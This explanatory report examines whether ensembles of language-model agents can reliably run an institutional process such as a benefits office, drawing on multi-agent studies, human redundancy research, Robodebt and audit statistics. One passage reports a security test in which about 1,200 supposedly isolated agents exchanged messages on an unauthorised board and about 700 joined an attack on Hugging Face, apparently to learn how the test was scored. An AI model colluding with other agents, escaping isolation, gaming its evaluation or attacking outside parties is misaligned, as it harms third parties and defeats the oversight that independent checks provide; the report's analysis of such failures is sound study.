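Debate did the most harm on arithmetic. A single Qwen agent got 81% of the sums right, and a plain vote got 99% right. When every agent read all the others' answers, the group scored 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after three. When a central agent combined the answers, the group scored 43% after two rounds. Debate was slightly better than voting on some other tests, including medicine and common sense. It also beat voting by about two points on medicine when the agents played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist.

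Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model that works like an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for an answer. An agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, and after each round it adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it has seen. Suppose three of the five balls in each urn stand for the right answer. An agent that sees one other answer has a 60% chance of adding a right ball, which makes four out of six, and a 40% chance of adding a wrong one, which makes three out of six. The average share of right balls, weighted by these chances, is still 60%.

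Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. An individual agent can drift towards the truth or away from it, but on average debate moves agents in neither direction. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy did stay roughly flat from round to round. A vote taken after a debate can still be less accurate than one taken before it, because the agents have influenced one another.

The proof assumes that agents only count answers. An agent that can recognise a good argument should give it more weight than a bad one, so debate could help such agents. The models in these tests date from 2024 and most are small, so newer ones may well argue better. In a limited check, the larger Qwen2.5-32B did about as well with a plain vote as with debate.

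The researchers also tested giving right answers an advantage. They used the answer key to lock an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, while the other agents could still change theirs. On formal logic, this raised accuracy after five rounds from 50.0% to 68.3%. Without the key, they tried favouring the majority's answer, which improved debate, but its average score was still slightly below that of a plain vote. The office has no answer key, but it could lock any salary that matches the payroll record and let the agents discuss only the rest.

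The 2026 paper *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* gives examples of two ways a group of agents can mislead itself. In the first, agents criticised one another's estimates, which led a correct minority to give up its view. In the second, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

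### How divided work goes wrong

When independent agents vote on one answer, it matters little which agents communicate with each other. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik point out that it matters much more when a task consists of claims that depend on one another, because checking one claim can help determine whether the claims connected to it are correct.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied failures in seven popular systems that divide work between agents. They closely examined 150 records of such work and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The final version covers more than 1,600 records, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labelled them. The shares below come from an earlier, smaller version, as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports them.

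| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | Disobeying the task description, repeating steps, losing the conversation history | 41.8% |
| Agents working at cross purposes | Failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input | 36.9% |
| Verification | Checking the output inadequately | 21.3% |

These are shares of the failures found, so they don't measure how often the systems failed. But they suggest that a final check would leave many problems uncorrected at their source.

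In a passage that Patel and colleagues quote, the study argues that better models will not be enough, since even capable people can fail badly in a poorly structured organisation. This is only partly convincing, because models that follow instructions better should disobey task descriptions less often. But even an excellent agent can't use a fact that nobody passed on, and it may not know to ask for it.

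Giving each agent its own private context removes some of these problems and creates others. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), these agents have no shared history to lose, but an agent may never discover that another could have done the job, or may delegate work and then fail to use the result.

### Does a central checker contain errors?

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives the same limit for divided work that Aksu gives for chains. With *n* agents, the chance of failure is at most *n* times the chance that one part is wrong. If the benefits office gave each of a claim's ten decisions to a different agent, about 9.6% of claims would still contain an error. A central agent that found and corrected 80% of the errors would lower the share to about 2.0%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the central agent is equally likely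 to catch each one.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organising agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. Each structure had the same tools, instructions and limit on the total text its agents could generate, so none could score higher just by generating more. (Kim, Gu and colleagues are a different team from the one that counted how often models choose the same wrong answer.)

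Agents in the independent structure worked separately, and a program joined their outputs. Agents in the decentralised structure discussed the work with each other. In the centralised structure, a coordinating agent handed out tasks and checked the results. The hybrid structure combined this coordination with direct discussion between agents. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks. A turn is one round of reasoning and response, and the last column is the researchers' estimate of how much errors grow in the record of a run.

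| Structure | Tasks completed | Extra turns compared with one agent | Error amplification in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

Groups of agents working separately failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2, so the figure of 17.2 doesn't mean that the groups failed 17 times as often. The limit in *Biological Motifs* would allow at most a fourfold increase for teams of up to four agents. Kim and colleagues derive the 17.2 from the text the agents generated, as an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause. This estimate is hard to interpret for agents that didn't coordinate at all. The measure also didn't significantly predict which systems succeeded after the researchers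 controlled for other features, such as efficiency.

The comparison is also not evidence against voting. The program that joined the independent agents' outputs did not compare them or take a majority vote, so nothing could remove an error.

Groups whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Centralised groups were especially good at avoiding omissions, such as forgetting an earlier fact. Yet they completed no more tasks overall, probably because discussion and checking used up much of the fixed budget. Hybrid groups also introduced errors of their own. Their agents misread messages, clashed over who should do what or worked from different versions of the facts in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised groups.

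The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, centralised groups raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study a company's official filings while others looked at regulation and operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. On a planning task in the video game Minecraft, the same structure cut the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. There, one agent looked up a recipe and another checked which materials were available, but a single agent could see both at once, so only the third agent did any necessary work.

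Adding agents tended to worsen performance when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The benefits office's model is far above that level on single decisions. But the statistical effect behind the threshold was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many effects, so the office should treat the threshold only as a reason to run its own comparison.

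A central agent can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of a false claim much like that of an infection. In each round, an agent that holds the error passes it along each connection at a rate *β* and drops it at a rate *δ*. While few agents hold the error, it grows if

*β* × *ρ* > *δ*,

where *ρ* measures how densely the agents are connected. If five agents all read one another's messages, *ρ* is 4, so the error spreads unless agents drop it more than four times as readily as they pass it along any one connection. If four agents communicate only through a fifth, *ρ* is 2. This lower number might seem to favour a central agent, but in the experiments errors spread quickly through groups with one, because whatever it repeats reaches everyone. A coordinator that checks what it receives contains errors, whereas one that merely forwards it broadcasts them.

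### What is lost at a handover

An agent that finishes its part of a job usually passes on a summary instead of its whole context. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of this summary by comparing two set-ups with the same maximum number of steps. In one, a single agent worked through a planned series of subtasks and could see all its earlier work. In the other, separate agents did the same subtasks and received only a short note from the agent before them.

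The table shows how much separate agents gained or lost, in percentage points, compared with the single agent. The models are ordered from weakest on the left to strongest on the right.

| Task | What the next agent needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using household objects | Where the object is | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Broad web research | Almost nothing, because the searches are separate | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
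| Travel plans, common-sense rules | Mostly local details | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| Online shopping | Prices, features and pages already visited | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Office work | Exact names, times and record numbers | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Travel plans, strict limits | The whole plan so far | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

Separate agents did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons, but never on office work, the task closest to deciding a benefit claim. The strongest model gained little from short notes and did much worse when it had to keep a whole travel plan consistent.

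The researchers explain the pattern with a formula from information theory. If *M* is everything the first agent has in its context and *m* is the note it passes on, the gain from the handover is

*H*(*M* | *m*) − *β* × Δ.

The first term is the amount of information the note leaves out. Omitting information helps because irrelevant material distracts the next agent. Δ is the amount of the omitted information that the next agent needed, and *β* is the weight given to that loss. This *β* is unrelated to the *β* for spreading errors. Since Δ can't be larger than the first term, a handover does harm only when *β* is greater than 1. Yu and colleagues take *β* to be larger for stronger models, which cope better with irrelevant material and so gain less from a short note. But they never measured *β*, and they used their own judgement to decide how much each task's handovers had to contain. The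 formula therefore explains the direction of the effects better than it predicts their size.

They also deliberately removed needed facts from the notes. In the shopping task, giving only the product's name in the note lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 30.3% to 22.5% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 45.0% to 44.0%. Success rates on household tasks fell by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and an agent that isn't told where an object is can often look for it.

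The comparison also makes separate agents look better than they would to somebody choosing a system, because the single agent had to follow the planned subtasks, which often made it worse. When it did not have to follow them, a single GPT-4o-mini agent completed 35.3% of the shopping tasks, compared with 30.3% for separate agents with full notes.

A note can contain everything the next agent needs but leave out something a later agent needs. Suppose one agent reads a claimant's letter and passes on the new address in a note, a second uses the address to find the local rent limit, and a third sets the date of the first payment, which depends on when the claimant moved. If the note doesn't give the date of the move, the third agent may use the date of the letter instead. The office could avoid this by keeping the original letter where every agent can read it.

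### A program translated by many agents

Large jobs can nevertheless succeed when something outside the group checks the work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how copies of Anthropic's Claude model translated all 535,496 lines of Bun, his tool for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. He reports that the project took 11 days, with about 50 automated workflows and himself as the only supervising engineer. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, as he discloses, so his account is also good publicity for the model.

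According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner divided the rewrite among four separate copies of the code, with 16 Claude agents on each. The translation itself took about two days. Every change went through two adversarial reviews, which look for faults, before it was saved. Sumner had forbidden the agents to run slow commands, including the one that builds Rust programs, so nobody yet knew whether the parts would fit together.

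After two rounds of review, the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, still reported about 1,600 errors, or one for every 335 lines of the original. Claude then needed about 12 hours to fix them. Some arose because parts of the program depended on one another in a circle, which a reviewer looking at one change might easily miss. The compiler would have rejected the same code however many agents had approved it.

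A compiler doesn't check that a program does the right thing. With a translation, the old program defines the correct behaviour, so anyone can check the new one by running both on the same input. The benefits office has no earlier program that always decides claims correctly.

Actual use provided another check. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since 17 June 2026, that it starts 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed the change. In July, Willison (2026) found that his own copy of Claude Code contained a Bun version number higher than that of any public release, which supports the claim that Anthropic was shipping an unreleased one. A test release of the Rust version was also publicly available. This confirms that people were running the new code, but their use of it is weak evidence about faults that appear only in unusual conditions.

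### Hundreds of mathematical manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that the program Lean can check, and OpenAI says that the others may contain errors. The translated program had to work as a whole, but most of these manuscripts do not depend on one another, and a false proof in one affects only those that rely on it.

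OpenAI had published smaller batches before. In February it released attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), and noted that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In August it presented ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI said that the model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote formal versions (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

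At the last stage the model does most of the work, but the result has to pass Lean, a proof checker. The model can still mistranslate the theorem into formal language, and Lean might then correctly accept a proof of a slightly different statement. Somebody who understands the mathematics has to compare the original theorem with the formal version, which is usually far quicker than checking the whole proof.

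Manuscripts without a formal proof still need expert readers. If one mathematician took a week to read each manuscript carefully, reading all 722 would take almost 14 years. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent check of the whole collection.

### When agents share an aim

In both jobs, the strongest check came from something that took no part in producing the work. Agents that check one another may all have the same reason to break the rules.

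METR reported in August 2026 on a security test that OpenAI had run the month before with about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

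Calculations of independence between agents usually concern wrong answers. Here a large group of agents shared an improper aim instead, and a vote would have shown broad agreement. The agents had also found a way to communicate, so their number is a poor guide to how many separate decisions they made. Cutting off their messages would not have made them fully independent, because agents with the same training and the same score to improve may each find the same shortcut alone.

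## What do human institutions show about redundancy, review and appeal?

Courts, hospitals and benefits offices depend on people who make mistakes, copy one another and sometimes break rules together. These institutions become more reliable by having someone else review a decision, either before it takes effect or after an objection. Economists and political scientists have studied when this helps and when it makes things worse.

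### Who has to approve

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared ways of organising reviewers who sometimes misjudge projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. For example, an inventor turned down by one bank can try another.

Suppose an organisation receives 100 good projects and 100 bad ones. Each reviewer approves 80% of the good projects and 20% of the bad ones, independently of the others. The table also includes a committee of three that decides by majority.

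| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Hierarchy of two | 64 | 4 | 40 |
| Polyarchy of two | 96 | 36 | 40 |
| Majority of three | about 90 | about 10 | about 21 |

In this example, a second reviewer doesn't reduce the number of mistakes. Compared with a single reviewer, the hierarchy accepts 16 fewer bad projects and loses 16 more good ones, and the polyarchy does the reverse. The committee makes fewer mistakes in total, but the hierarchy of two does less damage if accepting a bad project costs more than four times as much as rejecting a good one. The polyarchy does less damage than the committee if rejecting a good project costs more than four times as much as accepting a bad one. These thresholds depend on the mix of projects. With nine good projects for every bad one, the hierarchy is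 the better choice only if accepting a bad project costs more than 36 times as much as rejecting a good one. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz also took account of the cost of each evaluation, and worked out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require.

The benefits office already has a hierarchy if several verifiers must all accept a claim, which is why each extra verifier sends back more correct claims. A right of appeal creates a polyarchy, because a refused claimant gets a second chance. If every refused claimant appealed to an equally good second reviewer, the office would pay 96% of deserving claims and 36% of undeserving ones. Auditing granted claims lowers both percentages. An office that considers wrongful refusals the worse error should therefore put more staff on appeals than on audits.

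A second review adds nothing if the second reviewer always agrees with the first. For example, if a program accepts 80 good projects and 20 bad ones, two identical copies accept the same projects whether the organisation requires one approval or both.

### The case for overlap

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Landau (1969) cited von Neumann to argue that an organisation with enough overlap can be more reliable than any of its parts. He applied this to public administration, where reformers regarded overlap between agencies as waste. The paper opens with an emergency landing he experienced as a passenger, in which the pilot compensated for a rudder problem by using other features of the aircraft.

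Overlap also helps an organisation notice its mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's argument that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives the example of the US Defense Department, which was paying over $400 million on average for a rocket launch and did not learn that one could cost under $100 million until SpaceX built its own rocket.

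SpaceX was informative because it worked differently from the existing supplier. Landau's pilot also needed a different way to steer, which a second rudder with the same defect would not have provided. Extra calls to the same model are more like a second rudder with the same defect than like a supplier that works differently.

Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, apply the argument to NASA. During the Apollo programme, NASA developed alternative designs in parallel, and a unit outside the normal chain of command reviewed every critical decision, including whether to launch. For the space shuttle, NASA cut parallel development and testing to save money. Landau and Chisholm argue that this "virtually guaranteed" the destruction of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. That claim is too strong, since they chose the case after the accident and do not examine lean programmes that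 succeeded. They also acknowledge that three astronauts died in a fire during Apollo.

Human institutions show more convincingly why a second opinion can be worthless. During the Vietnam War, the *New York Times* reported that Buddhists had taken over the radio station in Hue. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, called the American consul there, who denied it. The consul later admitted to a *Times* journalist that the report was true. He had denied it because he sensed from Rusk's question that Rusk didn't want it to be true. An office that asks a model to confirm that a refusal was correct may likewise get the answer it seems to want, so it should ask the model to decide the claim without revealing the first decision.

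### When a backup makes things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons that apply to many other systems.

The first is that an extra component can bring down all the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures, such as fires, also destroy the other engines. Suppose each engine has a 10% chance of failing on a flight, and the aircraft can land with one. With *n* engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is

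1 − (1 − 0.04)^*n* + 0.06^*n*.

The last term is the chance that every engine fails harmlessly, and the rest is the chance that at least one fails destructively. The result is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three, so the third engine does more harm than good. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave its 777 two engines.

The office can add voters fairly safely if each is a model call that only returns a vote, because such a call can't damage the other votes in this way. Every agent with permission to change records, such as the claimant's file, adds a risk because all the other agents may rely on what it writes.

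Sagan's second reason is shirking: people try less hard when they expect somebody else to do the job. In his illustration, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that the result depends heavily on that assumption. The table shows results for three of the cases he compared, counting the force as successful if at least one guard is.

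| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 | Each extra guard multiplies it by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | over 99% |

Bunn considered multiplication more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces without any sign that each guard becomes useless. But he noted that nobody had published data on how strong the effect was. Extra guards can also make each other more effective. Some guards said they would run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay if there were more of them.

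In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) criticised earlier work on overlapping agencies for taking each agency's behaviour as given, when real agencies choose how hard to work and may not share the government's aims. Staff who review a model's work can likewise put in less effort because other checks exist, although a model call can't respond to other calls that it has no information about. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, approvals without a comment doubled as the workload grew.

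Sagan's third reason is that people take more risks when they have a backup. He blamed this for the Challenger accident. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in the booster rocket, and the second was supposed to hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would affect the first ring. Four managers at the rocket's manufacturer had supported a delay. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold stiffened both rings.

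The official inquiry explained the decision differently, stressing pressure to keep to the schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to accept warning signs as normal. Landau and Chisholm use the same accident to argue for more redundancy. Their view is compatible with Sagan's, because the duplicate ring was vulnerable to the same cold as the first, and NASA had given up much of the independent testing that might have revealed this.

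*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates all three effects. The risk of a traitor among the guards could make hiring more of them counterproductive, partly because the site's capacity to supervise guards did not grow with their number. Shirking wasted effort and made that problem worse. Riskier behaviour did not reduce security by itself, but it left the site more exposed to traitors. The simulation shows that Sagan's reasoning is coherent, but its numbers are assumptions, so it can't show how often these effects occur in real organisations.

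### Double checking in medicine

Researchers have measured the effect of a second check in breast screening, where many programmes have two specialists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). A 2008 systematic review by Taylor and Potts combined 17 comparisons of double with single reading. Overall, double reading found more cancers but also recalled more women for further tests, as expected when either reader can order a recall. In programmes that settled disagreements by arbitration, usually with a third reader, double reading raised the odds of finding a cancer by about 8% and lowered the odds of a recall by about 6%. The effects varied a lot between studies, but the pattern matches the table of projects, where only the committee of three reduced both kinds of mistake.

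The evidence for having two nurses check a medicine is weaker. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%. If the second nurse had independently caught nine errors in ten, the rate would have fallen to about 0.3. The study's researchers doubted that the difference was large enough to matter to patients.

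Later studies have not settled whether double checking reduces errors. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that one systematic review found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer errors than single checking. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites a review by Koyama and colleagues as showing that double checking is not effective, but adds that this may reflect poor reporting of whether nurses did the checks. These findings don't establish that double checking fails, because some of the studies were far too small. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that recorded five errors in seven months of double checking and four in seven months of single checking, which is too few to show whether either method is better.

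Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, found that hospitals widely require double-checking, but that nurses often skip it when other work is pressing or don't do it independently. If the first nurse reads out the dose and the second nods, a wrong dose may well go unnoticed. Interruptions make this worse, and each nurse may rely on the other to notice a problem.

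Software can prevent some of these failures. A program can require a second model call on every claim, withhold the first answer from that call and record that it took place. But the program can't make two calls to the same model independent, so even though the check would always be done, the office would still have to measure its value. The nurses' experience suggests counting the errors each check catches instead of the checks performed.

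### A wrong rule, applied consistently

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to reclaim benefits it believed it had overpaid. A program, which did not use a language model, compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual earnings in tax records. If the two differed and the person did not supply payslips or other details, the program spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights it covered and used the average to calculate a debt.

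Suppose a student earns $26,000 from July to December, then claims benefits from January to June and correctly reports no income. A tax record for the whole year gives an average of $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The program calculates that the student failed to report $13,000 of income while on benefits, and issues a demand for repayment. The student owes nothing, because Australian law based the benefit on what a person earned in each fortnight.

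The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

The program did what its designers intended, so running many copies and taking a vote would have produced the same debt. Separate teams of programmers would probably have agreed as well if the government had told them all to use averages. The mistake was in the instructions, whereas in Knight and Leveson's experiment the programmers introduced the shared mistakes themselves.

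People could find the error by comparing the rule with the law, and some did so early. The Royal Commission's report describes how government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but officials went ahead. The government also reduced staff's role in examining discrepancies and left the people concerned to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

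By early 2017, many people were complaining to the agency, to journalists and to members of parliament. In a report that April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, criticised how the agency communicated with people but did not decide whether averaging was lawful. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

People also appealed, and from March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The agency accepted each ruling for the person concerned and did not challenge it at a higher level, but it kept using averages for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions made at Carney's level, so other people could not easily find out about them.

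Court cases stopped the practice more than two and a half years after Carney's first rulings. When one woman sued in 2019, the agency reduced her debt to zero, which removed much of the reason for a ruling. In a second case, the government conceded in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was not valid, and the Federal Court made a declaration to that effect. The government had announced a few days earlier that it would stop relying on averages alone.

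### Correcting the case and correcting the rule

Appeals can reveal some errors that voting can't. In the benefits office, the model usually mistakes a yearly bonus for monthly pay, and after a vote 499 of the 500 affected claims are wrong. If one in ten of these families appeals, the office receives about 50 appeals on the same point. The mistake wins the vote because the model makes it so consistently, but that consistency also makes it easy to notice in the appeals. Staff would learn little from reading 50 appeals about unrelated errors together.

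The office benefits from this only if it acts on the pattern. If it corrects the 50 cases one at a time, about 450 families stay underpaid, and the model makes the same mistake next year. Australia's benefits agency corrected cases one at a time for more than two years. An appeal body therefore needs a way to make the office reconsider other decisions, such as publishing its rulings or referring repeated faults to someone who can change the rule.

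Appeals rarely reveal overpayments, and they can miss wrongful refusals too. People who are wrongly refused may not know the decision is wrong, especially if the letter doesn't show how the office calculated their income. Those with the least money or time may also find it hardest to appeal. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that decisions are right.

### How models differ from staff

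Staff in different offices interpret a rule differently. This is unfair to claimants, but a wrong interpretation may affect only some of them, and two offices may notice that they disagree. If every office uses the same model, a misreading affects all claimants at once, and no office's decisions differ from the others'. But the organisation can correct the misreading everywhere in one step, while retraining thousands of caseworkers could take months.

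The faster an office decides claims, the more faulty decisions it can make before an appeal reveals the problem. If an appeal takes six months, the benefits office decides about 50,000 more claims before it learns of a fault. A model could decide the whole year's claims in a day, and every decision would be final before the first complaint arrived. Institutions rely on delays that nobody designed as safeguards, such as the weeks a file waits for a caseworker.

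A nurse or caseworker who ignores an obvious error can lose a job or a licence. A model has neither, so it lacks one reason to be careful. But people's careers can also discourage honesty, as they did with the consul in Hue, and Robodebt continued for four years although officials and ministers were answerable for it. Personal liability is therefore an unreliable safeguard even among people. An organisation that uses models has to decide who answers for a wrong decision, and whether that person has the time and authority to stop one. The resulting legal duties vary between countries.

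Models are easier to test than people. Bunn recommended that nuclear sites use mock attacks to learn how the size of a guard force affects its performance, but these exercises are expensive, and the guards know the attacks aren't real. An office can run a model on 10,000 old claims every night, changing one fact in each to see whether the decision changes as it should.

The test still needs correct answers from another source. Officials could have taken old cases with complete payslips, calculated each debt once from the payslips and once from the average, and compared the results. Doing this in an ordinary spreadsheet would have revealed the fault before the first letter went out. Comparing the program with past decisions would have been less reliable, because Australian officials had sometimes used averages before the scheme existed. In those cases, the old and new decisions would have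 matched even if both were wrong.

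## What would have to hold for an ensemble to run an institutional workflow?

Seven conditions would have to hold for an ensemble to run one of an organisation's processes. The organisation can't infer from benchmark scores or a solved puzzle that the ensemble will handle the organisation's own cases, but it can test each condition. A failed test need not end the project, because staff can take over the steps or kinds of case that failed.

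| Condition | How to test it | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The process splits into steps without losing context that a step needs | Have some staff decide cases from the extracts that the calls receive, and others from the whole file | Give the step more of the file, merge it with another step or leave it to staff |
| The right answer is the likeliest one in every class of case, including rare ones | In each class, call the model many times on cases with known answers | Find better evidence for that class or send it to staff |
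| The co-failure rate is below the tolerated error rate | Count the audited cases on which every model is wrong | Add a different source of evidence |
| The organisation knows each verifier's false-acceptance rate | Run the verifier on the model's own mistakes | Give its acceptances no weight until somebody has measured it |
| Shared records stay correct | Compare a sample of entries with documents from outside the system | Stop models from changing records without a separate check |
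| Staff find and reverse errors before they do harm | Measure how long planted errors survive, and compare this with how soon decisions take effect | Delay the decisions or have a person approve them |
| Someone is answerable for the results | Have that person stop the process in a drill | Don't start |

Caseworkers disagree even when they have the same file, so the test of context needs a baseline. If two groups with the whole file disagree on 3% of claims, and a group with only the extracts disagrees with them on 8%, the extracts are probably missing something. Reading the claims behind the difference should show what is missing, such as a letter about a partner leaving.

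To test the second condition, the benefits office might take 300 claims of each kind and call the model 20 times on every decision. The calls are cheap, and most of the cost is staff time. At half an hour per claim, staff need 150 hours for each kind to establish the right answers. The right answer has to be the model's most common answer on nearly every claim, not only on average.

Somebody also has to list the kinds of claim, and the list will have gaps, so a claim that fits no tested kind should go to staff by default. Rhodes designed his automatic checks this way. If a record lacks a field that a check needs, or the check crashes, the condition goes to a judge, so a broken check leads to an extra call and doesn't let a violation through.

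An organisation can use the co-failure rate to rule out a panel before building the system. For the 67 models that Chen tested on mathematics problems, the lowest plausible rate was 3.0%. An organisation that could tolerate errors on only 1% of such cases could therefore reject the whole panel, whatever voting rule it planned to use.

A low co-failure rate is less informative, because it only means that at least one model usually has the right answer. Chen also tested four programs that predict which of 15 models will answer a question best. Perfect predictions would have scored 4.4 percentage points higher than the best single model. The most successful program achieved about 9% of that gain, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Another program used a language model given a description of each model's strengths, and it chose the same model for every question.

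Testing a verifier requires wrong answers, and an ensemble that works well gives few wrong final answers. The outvoted answers are mostly real mistakes by the same models, so the office can store them and run the verifier on them. It should add errors found on appeal, because voting already catches the outvoted mistakes, and the verifier may do worse on errors that voting misses.

### What a clean audit can prove

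Suppose a process gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. The chance that *n* randomly chosen cases are all right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. A clean audit rules out an error rate, with 95% confidence, if a process with that rate would pass the audit less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *e*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*e* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an audit of 3,000 cases finds no errors, the error rate is therefore probably below one in 1,000. The table assumes that an auditor decides each case again from scratch and takes half an hour to do so.

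| Error rate to rule out | Cases to audit without finding an error | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,500,000 |

The benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year, so certifying an error rate of one per million would take 30 years of claims, and auditing them would take about 940 people working for a year. Any new model, form or rule during that time would restart the count. If errors are independent, voting should leave one wrong claim a year, but confirming even that rate would take three years of audits that found no errors.

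The limit rises quickly when the audit finds errors. One error among *n* cases raises it to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. An office that found a single error in 3,000 claims could conclude only that fewer than one in about 630 were wrong.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they overlook one error in five, a clean audit gives a limit of 3.75/*n* instead of 3/*n*. They will also mark some correct decisions as wrong. If they do this once in 1,000 claims, an audit of three million would raise 3,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to resolve each one. No sample is large enough to reveal a mistake that the auditors share with the system. Officials who thought income averaging was lawful could have audited every Robodebt demand and found nothing wrong.

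Also, the limit applies only to the average case. If ten claims a year are of some unusual kind, a random audit of 3,000 claims has a 74% chance of including none of them. The model could get all ten wrong every year without affecting the audit's result.

An audit can realistically establish error rates of around one in 1,000. That would be an improvement for many administrative processes, but it is far from zero errors. An organisation could try to infer a much lower rate by combining checks. Two checks that each miss one error in 1,000 should together miss one in a million if they fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can confirm independence for such rare failures.

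### Where to spend the audit hours

Among the usual methods, only a random audit estimates the overall error rate directly, so the office should run one continuously. Other methods find particular kinds of error with fewer hours of work.

A targeted audit samples extra cases from the classes where errors are most likely or most harmful. If the office audits 300 claims in each of 20 uncommon classes and finds no errors, the error rate in each class is probably below 1%. This takes 3,000 hours. A class with only ten claims a year is too small for this, but staff could decide all ten themselves in five hours. When the office calculates an overall error rate, it has to weight the targeted results by the size of each class, or the unusual claims will count too heavily.

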